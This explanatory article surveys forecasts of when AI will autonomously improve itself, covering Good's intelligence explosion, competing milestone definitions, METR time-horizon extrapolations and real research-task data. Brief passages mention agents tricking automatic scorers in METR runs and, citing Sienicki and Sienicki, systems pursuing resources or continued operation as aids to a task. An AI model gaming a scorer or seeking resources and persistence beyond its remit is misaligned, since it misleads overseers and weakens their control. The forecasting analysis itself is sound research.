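# Forecasts of when AI will improve itself autonomously and strategically

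## What is being forecast, and what a range of 5 to 15 years says

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at the next round of building. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, mostly as speculation. It became a practical matter in the mid-2020s, when developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) began to hand parts of their research to agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a code terminal or a browser. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, one of these developers, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic believes that no such system exists yet and that its arrival is not inevitable.

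Forecasts of when AI will improve itself autonomously and strategically range from a couple of years to several decades. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI is progressing, and some comes from people using the same name for different events. The common estimate of "5 to 15 years" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which event it refers to.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion",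 in which progress keeps speeding up because each generation builds the next one faster. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea further back. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and Good himself had sketched the explosion in 1959.

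Good's argument doesn't include a date. He gave one separately, judging it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't affect the argument, which is about what would follow if the machine existed.

Good's argument that a machine could design a better one leaves open how much better it would be and how much work each round would take. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, says it is possible that self-improvement fizzles out quickly, or that each further round demands rapidly growing resources. Good also assumed that the machine would beat people at everything before it designed anything. In present-day forecasts, it only needs to be good at AI research, and the loop can begin while people are still doing part of the work. This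 makes an early start more plausible but also much harder to recognise, because self-improvement no longer begins at one obvious moment.

### Four things called self-improvement

In the narrowest sense of self-improvement, a model trains on material that it produced itself. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It used no human games, played itself millions of times, and within days could defeat earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. Its successor AlphaZero also used computing time to search for good moves, then trained on the results so that the next search started from better guesses. The design of the program stays fixed throughout. The rules of Go also determine exactly who won, whereas ordinary text has no perfect scorer. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naive repeated training on a model's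 own output leads to a plateau or even degeneration.

A program can also rewrite the software it works with, such as its search procedure or the scripts it calls, without changing the underlying model. The theoretical ideal is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. It would need complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove. Practical systems rely on tests instead of proofs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer picks the good ones. The system has found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for chips in production. AI training consists largely of multiplying matrices, so gains like these feed back into AI development, but people still chose the targets and wrote the scorers.

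Company reports on self-improvement are mostly about AI that helps human AI researchers work faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts this work with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Such AI can transform the last five phases and leave the first unchanged. Genewein and colleagues count this kind of assistance as a weak loop of recursive improvement, and think such loops are arguably already at work. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher, Yang, who sees AI that writes code for developers as progress for the developer but not yet as genuine self-improvement, because the loop may stop after one turn if a system can't tell whether what it made is good.

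The strongest sense is AI that runs the research itself, from choosing experiments to training the next model. Most people have this in mind when they ask for a date, but its boundary is blurred. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an October 2026 event of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement (RSI) would make sense, and its members soon realised that they had to be clearer about what they meant by the term. One question is whether it counts as RSI if people still carry out some steps and the whole process is merely much faster, which Conitzer thinks already seems true. Another is whether it counts if people only supply more hardware or approve proposals along the way. Approval may mean little in practice. Conitzer compares it to a bail judge who sees that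 an opaque system has labelled the defendant "high-risk" and will rarely go against the label. Two observers of the same laboratory could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree by years about when self-improvement began.

### "Autonomous" and "strategic"

These cases differ in how autonomous and how strategic the AI is. A system is autonomous to the extent that it completes a task without human help. Self-improvement is strategic when the AI itself decides what to improve, plans over months, and secures what the plan needs, such as computing power, data, money or access.

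A system can have the first property without the second, as a small trial of Conitzer's makes plain. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train from scratch as large a language model as it could in its current environment. He gave no real detail on how to proceed. The AI did the entire job. When he next asked it to improve the small model, it tried out and evaluated all kinds of changes, apparently with some success. All of this was autonomous and none of it was strategic. Conitzer picked the goal both times, and the AI made do with whatever computing power its environment offered. (The product was also far weaker than the AI that made it, so nothing recursive happened either.)

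The same division holds in serious research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which people chose an open problem in AI safety and created the scoring rubric, and agents designed every experiment. Anthropic compares such cases to stages in an employee's career. Beginners fix a bug that someone else has specified, more experienced employees receive a goal and work out the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An AI can work autonomously at the middle stage without making any strategic decisions. Conceivably, an AI could also do the reverse and set a laboratory's priorities while people write the code.

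People disagree about how much it matters that AI lacks the judgement to choose research problems. One view is that research consists mostly of choosing the right problem, so an AI without this judgement remains an assistant however fast it works. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, AI could greatly speed up its own development while people still choose every direction, because each person would steer far more work than before. Anthropic also concedes that it is unclear whether present methods can produce this judgement. If its reply is right, forecasts of very rapid AI progress and of strategic self-improvement are about different things, and the first could come true many years before the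 second.

A machine can be strategic without having desires. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence as separate conditions for one kind of catastrophe. They point out that extra resources or continued operation can help a system complete a task even when neither is its final goal. Whether a given system pursues them depends on the system and the constraints around it. Strategy in this sense is therefore a behaviour that people can test for.

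### The milestones that forecasters use

Forecasters avoid some of the vagueness by naming a milestone. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has a mathematical model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose milestones include an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI has announced two research goals. Two safety policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (cited here in its April 2025 version) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also set thresholds at which the companies are supposed to apply stronger safeguards.

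| Milestone | Who uses it | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question is about feasibility, not adoption. |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | AI can take over all the coding work of an AI company. |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | AI can take over AI research as a whole, with better judgement than people about what to try. |
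| Automated research intern | OpenAI | Working under human direction, a system completes clearly specified research tasks, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | A system can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. |
| "High" self-improvement capability | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. |
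| "Critical" self-improvement capability | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | AI research is fully automatic. The sign is either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. |
| Two years of progress in one | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI speeds up development so much that two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, fit into one. |

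HLMI is by far the broadest of these. It covers every task, including many unrelated to building AI, so an AI could take over AI research long before it met the definition of HLMI. Survey forecasts of HLMI are therefore poor estimates of when AI will improve itself, although writers often use them that way.

The automated coder is much narrower. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a news item from AI Productivity, paraphrases the definition to say that a company has one if it would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This wording is helpful because it depends on what a firm would give up, so nobody has to agree on what "full automation" means. Such a company could still need people to decide which experiments should get computing time.

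That skill is called research taste, and it separates the automated coder from the superhuman AI researcher. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses "timelines" in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) for the time until either of these exists. "Takeoff" is the time from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and beyond. Someone can expect a late start and a fast takeoff, or the reverse. A range of 5 to 15 years is a timelines forecast and doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

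OpenAI has set exact dates for its two goals but defined them rather loosely. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described them as an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The Information reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the second goal as systems that can do more advanced AI research. OpenAI defined the intern in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached the first goal. The intern works under human direction, and the researcher would work under human supervision. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

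Anthropic's threshold and part of OpenAI's Critical level are based on AI's effect on the speed of progress. A laboratory could therefore reach such a threshold without an autonomous researcher, by doubling its pace while people still directed every project. It could also have an excellent automated researcher and remain below the threshold because it lacked the computing power to run the experiments.

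None of the eight definitions requires strategic self-improvement. The superhuman AI researcher and the Critical level come closest, but they require only that a system can do the research, not that it sets the purpose of the research or obtains the chips for it. A forecast date for any of these milestones is therefore, at most, an estimate of the earliest date for strategic self-improvement.

### Where "5 to 15 years" comes from

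The range of 5 to 15 years appears in 2026 pages of the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. EA Crux Project's *Self-Improvement and Recursive Enhancement* contains the same text, in a copy stored on 9 January 2026. Its risk table gives the "Timeline" as medium-term, 5 to 15 years. A note beside the range gives "conservative" estimates of 10 to 30 years and "aggressive" projections of 5 to 10 years for "meaningful autonomous research". The row cites no forecaster, survey or calculation, so the range's appearance on the site adds no support for it.

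The conservative and aggressive estimates together cover 5 to 30 years. The headline range of 5 to 15 years covers all of the aggressive estimate but only the first quarter of the conservative one, and the table includes no reason for leaving out the rest. The aggressive estimate is also for meaningful autonomous research, while the page is about self-improvement and recursive enhancement. The milestones show that these could be years apart.

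The best-documented first-hand statement of a similar range comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and his fellow laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad cognitive competence, which was once thought to be decades or even centuries away. On 12 August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he put his own estimate for human-level AI at "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

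Bengio's forecast only loosely resembles "5 to 15 years". Its upper end is five years later, and it is about human-level AI. He did expect superhuman systems to follow, but his reason, taken from Hinton, was that digital machines calculate exactly and share what they learn far faster than people can. That would not require AI to do AI research. There is no sign that the wiki's figure comes from his.

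Bengio gave different time estimates for other events. In a statement for Senator Chuck Schumer, he gave the three laureates' estimate for artificial general intelligence as "a few years to a few decades". He defined the term as systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work. In comments to a US advisory committee, he gave one to three years for direct threats from misuse, and "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty" for loss of control. Quoting any of these estimates as "Bengio's timeline" without naming the event would mislead readers.

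### What the range lacks

Bengio's sentence has a date of writing, a probability and an event. The bare range has none of the three.

Without a base year, a forecast of 5 to 15 years has no fixed end date. Counted from 2026, the range is 2031 to 2041, but a reader who finds the same page in 2030 and counts from then gets 2035 to 2045. Bengio's range is counted from August 2023, so it stays fixed at 2028 to 2043.

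The range "5 to 15 years" also lacks a probability. A forecast interval is a pair of dates together with the chance that the event falls between them. A forecaster expects to be wrong one time in ten with a 90% interval and half the time with a 50% interval. "5 to 15 years" could be either, or it could be a summary of what various people have said, in which case it isn't a probability statement. It also doesn't give a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Using the midpoint, 2036, as the median would be a mistake, because beliefs about such dates are usually lopsided. The event can't come earlier than tomorrow, but it can come arbitrarily late or never.

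A conditional forecast holds only if some stated condition is met. The HLMI surveys, for example, ask respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Many other forecasts assume, without saying so, that nobody slows AI down on purpose, although Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the things that could hold progress back. The range of 5 to 15 years in the wiki's table may also be conditional. A separate row puts the likelihood at 30 to 70%, depending on whether AI can achieve genuine research creativity. If the range applies only to the case where it can, the chance of self-improvement by 2041 is at most 30 to 70%, and somewhat lower if the range might be too early.

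By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 of a "likely chance (60%+)" of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028, as quoted on Apolo, a company blog. His forecast has an event, a probability and a deadline, so people will be able to check it. They could still disagree about the result, because Clark's event is a system that "could plausibly" build its successor on its own, and such a system might exist for some time before anyone let it try.

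## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, forecasters need a quantity that people have measured over several years. For automated AI research, they mostly use the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. METR publishes time horizons for frontier models, and they have grown exponentially since 2019. The AI Futures Project, as quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's test the "best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI. Forecasters extend the trend until it reaches a month or a year of human work, then read off the date.

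A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, expressed as the time people take to do them. It doesn't measure how long the AI can keep working. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on a set of tasks. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the easiest are single steps that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the long tasks, which is to write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took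 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

METR times contractors with about five years of relevant experience, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average on which one very slow attempt has little effect. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

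METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes it the results of each action. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Programs and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the automatic scorer instead of doing the work, and the reviewers correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. One way to write it is

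P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon and k is the steepness of the fall. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. With a horizon of 16 hours and k = 1, the model succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore four hours. A flatter curve could have the same 50% horizon and a far shorter 80% horizon.

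The method assumes that the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, but the relationship is an average over very different tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

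### The series and its doubling times

The table gives 50% horizons for models that were at or near the frontier when they appeared. The first five rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays those for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

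| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
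| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high. This change is small compared with the width of the intervals and the effect of changing the tasks. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

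With the new tasks, the early values are lower and the late ones higher, so the line is steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. The full series since 2019 still doubles every 196 days, or roughly seven months, because it relies on the old estimates for the earliest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a doubling time of roughly four months, close to the rate since 2023.

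So the choice of doubling time is mainly a judgement about the period since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a reason to expect a return to the slower rate. AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. They could expand it quickly as long as it used a small share of their computing power, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. The best guess in the post was that a slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027.

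No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the METR report's doubling time as about 3.6 months and the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as about a working week. These figures are second-hand and come from a different set of tasks, so they can't simply be added to the table.

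### From 16 hours to a working year

An extrapolation needs a starting task length, a target length and a doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the start. From 16 hours, a work-month of 167 hours is log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7.0 doublings away. Counting from mid-March 2026 gives the following dates.

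| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | about May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

Rounding 196 days up to seven full months moves the last date to April 2030.

The starting value is uncertain too. METR reported "at least 16 hours" because Mythos Preview had reached the top of what the tasks could measure, and the interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a four-month doubling time, AI would reach the work-year in December 2027 if it started at 55 hours, and at the end of October 2028 if it started at 8.5. A more than sixfold range in the starting value therefore moves the date by only 11 months. The doubling time matters more, since the slowest and fastest rates in the table give dates two years apart.

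The November report allows a rough check. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours when its release began in September 2026, the horizon had doubled 1.3 times in a little under six months, or once every 4.3 months. Extrapolating from 40 hours with the reported doubling time of 3.6 months gives a horizon of one work-year in May 2028, close to the middle row of the table.

Much faster extrapolations have done badly. After the release of Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted a jump on Anthropic's internal capabilities index into a horizon of 87 hours. It calculated that if the horizon then doubled every month, AI could complete tasks of more than five working years by the end of 2026 and of 300 years by mid-2027. This scenario extrapolated a trend from one unusually strong model, and the author rightly thought it unlikely. By September it would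 have required a horizon of about 2,800 hours, but METR's later tests gave about a week.

### The capabilities index as a second trend

Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (37, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) into one score per model. Harder tests can be added as models master the old ones, so the index doesn't saturate as a single benchmark does. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, faster than before. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

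In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both are consistent with the four-month estimate.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two measures share a weakness. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the metrics it examined, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier to apply. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are harder to check. A forecast about choosing research directions depends on progress in that kind of work.

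Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to reading anything into the shape of such curves. Calling progress steady or accelerating requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. Fourteen index points might be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. Measuring tasks in hours has the same problem, since going from one week to two may be a much harder step than going from one minute to two. Extrapolation can still be useful for prediction even if the trend doesn't measure anything fundamental, but then the only reason to expect the line to stay straight is that it has been straight so far.

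The index shows little sign of a new acceleration in 2026 among public models. Todd reports outside estimates that put Mythos Preview roughly on Epoch's existing trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models show a faster rate, but checking that requires evidence from inside the companies.

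### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, because the curve's position depends on where success turns into failure. There are hardly any tasks in the set that the best models can't do. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated". METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, wrote of the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In June METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and again did not regard the resulting time horizons as robust. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

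Measurements of how long people take are also weakest for long tasks. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the other 26. The November report added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer. Timing several experts on a month-long project is slow and expensive, so estimates are hard to avoid, but forecasts of when AI will complete such projects then rely on guesses about how long they take people.

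Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. The effect on forecast dates depends on the kind of error. If METR's contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be double its correct length. Correcting this would delay every extrapolated date by one doubling time, but wouldn't change the doubling time itself. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the line, and METR has the fewest measured times for long tasks.

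### Half the time or four times in five

Forecasts mostly use the 50% horizon, but an AI that fails half the time needs someone to check its work. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the success rate matters most when success is hard to verify and failure has serious consequences. A low success rate matters less in software, where tests catch many errors and programmers can undo most changes. But a failed experiment on a large model may use weeks of computing time before anyone notices the mistake.

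According to Todd, Opus 4.6 can do 14-hour tasks at 50% reliability (METR's estimate was slightly higher then) and one-hour tasks at 80%. The gap is smaller for Mythos Preview, whose horizon is about 16 hours at 50% reliability and, by Naam's reading of METR's chart, four hours at 80%. Starting from four hours instead of 16 adds two doublings, or eight months if the horizon doubles every four months. AI would then reach work-year tasks at 80% reliability in March 2029, compared with July 2028 at 50%.

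METR expects horizons at different reliability levels to follow similar trends, but Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for 50% reliability and on or slightly below the trend for 80%. Commenters on the forum post suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figures. If so, the 80% trend is the safer guide to the growth rate, though it also depends on a curve fitted to the same few long tasks.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

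METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. METR's original paper listed several ways in which the tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin makes them central to his criticism. The tasks require no coordination with other people or agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is often unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well.

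METR has measured part of the effect. Its *Notes* report a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. All of the changes passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result.

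How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the system. A programmer who has worked on it for years can fix in minutes what takes a capable newcomer hours. METR's contractors are newcomers, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

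None of this has to affect the growth rate. METR applied its method to nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The horizons differed greatly in length but grew at rates generally similar to the original seven-month doubling. If horizons for messy research work are shorter but grow at the same rate, the extrapolated dates need only a fixed delay. But these nine comparisons also used benchmarks, so testing whether progress on messy work keeps pace requires data from people doing their jobs.

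### What happens on real research tasks

OpenAI began publishing such data in September 2026 and extended them in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Both show how often agents succeed on tasks that the companies' own staff gave them, sorted by how long a person would need to complete them.

Naam, a technology writer, argues from these data that the benchmark-based charts are badly misleading about AI research. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because some researchers give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario, which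 the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is too long by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or the scenario implies.

OpenAI's summary stresses that the success rate rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

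A rough calculation shows that these figures are consistent with Naam's claim. It uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fits METR's type of curve to the two success rates. This gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes for March, and about 2.2 hours and 16 minutes for October. The 50% horizon thus doubled about every five months, not far from METR's rate, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. However, each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values are much less certain than the 50% values because they lie well outside the range of the data.

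Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, the horizon would have to double 9.8 times to reach a work-year. At five months per doubling, OpenAI's agents would complete half of work-year tasks in about November 2030, more than two years later than METR's trend implies with a four-month doubling time. The same calculation with the 80% horizon gives a date in the mid-2040s. The way that date was calculated makes it unsuitable as a forecast, but it shows that the slow growth Naam describes affects the date much more than the present gap does. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month rate, provided that both horizons grow equally fast.

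Forecasters had partly anticipated the gap. Naam acknowledges that METR expected experts in a field to work up to ten times as fast as its contractors, and that *AI 2027* warned of a significant difference between benchmark times and real ones. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher half an hour might take a METR contractor five hours, so part of the gap comes from timing different people. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only a factor of three to four, or about two doublings.

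Changes in the tasks could also hide progress. iXBT reports that OpenAI warned its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. People who trust an agent more will give it harder problems, so its success rate can stay flat while its ability grows. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are unlike real research, so neither kind of data is enough alone. Naam's figures are good evidence that today's agents are far less dependable than a horizon of a working week suggests. They are weaker evidence about the growth rate, because they cover only a few months in which the tasks may have changed.

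The AI Futures Project has not moved its dates back. In November 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the intelligence explosion seemed likely to come in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### From long tasks to directing research

Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would not establish how long a task must be before completing it amounts to directing research. METR counts work as one task only if nobody could easily split it up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. A long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A 2,000-hour task of this kind would require an agent to follow a plan for a year and revise it many times, but somebody else would still have chosen the system and decided what counts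 as repaired.

Todd describes a common argument that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months, so the horizon should eventually grow faster than exponentially. A commenter on his article who used to believe this points out that, by the same logic, a junior software developer who gets good at projects of several weeks would automatically be about as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project over several years. Senior developers have learned other things, such as which parts of a design will cause trouble later. An AI might acquire this knowledge in some other way, but practice on well-specified tasks doesn't obviously provide it.

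The November report offers some direct evidence about AI judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a normal part of its own researchers' work, and its staff judged none of the results useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are too few to establish how good AI judgement is, and models may improve quickly once developers train for it. But the same report puts the best models' horizons at about a week on tasks with checkable answers, so their judgement had not kept up with their ability to do such tasks.

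*METR Time Horizons* guesses that AI with a six-month horizon would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies, though people could still be choosing the problems. For strategic self-improvement, a forecaster might require a horizon of one year, or ten, because research programmes last that long. Each tenfold increase in the required horizon delays the forecast date by 13 months if horizons double every four months, and by 21 months if they double every 196 days. If directing research depends on a skill that longer tasks don't test, no horizon is long enough, and the trend can't be used to forecast strategic self-improvement.

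## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

Researchers have also tested AI agents on pieces of AI research, such as speeding up training code, reducing a model's tendency to deceive, and answering questions from papers that were not yet public. In most of these experiments a program scores the result, and in several, agents now beat skilled people. When experts judged whole research papers, the agents failed. For a forecast of strategic self-improvement, it matters whether this gap comes from the kind of work or from how people set up the tests.

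### Early comparisons with people

METR's RE-Bench (2024) consists of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. Agents and human experts worked on them under different time limits, and a program scored the results. The agents did better under short limits and the experts did better under long ones, as METR (2026) noted. PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether agents can replicate published AI research, showed the same pattern. A comparison at a single time limit can therefore favour either side.

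METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Even if an agent beats a person for $1,000, running it a second time adds little, because it already found much of what it can find in the first run. A person can go on to find other kinds of improvement.

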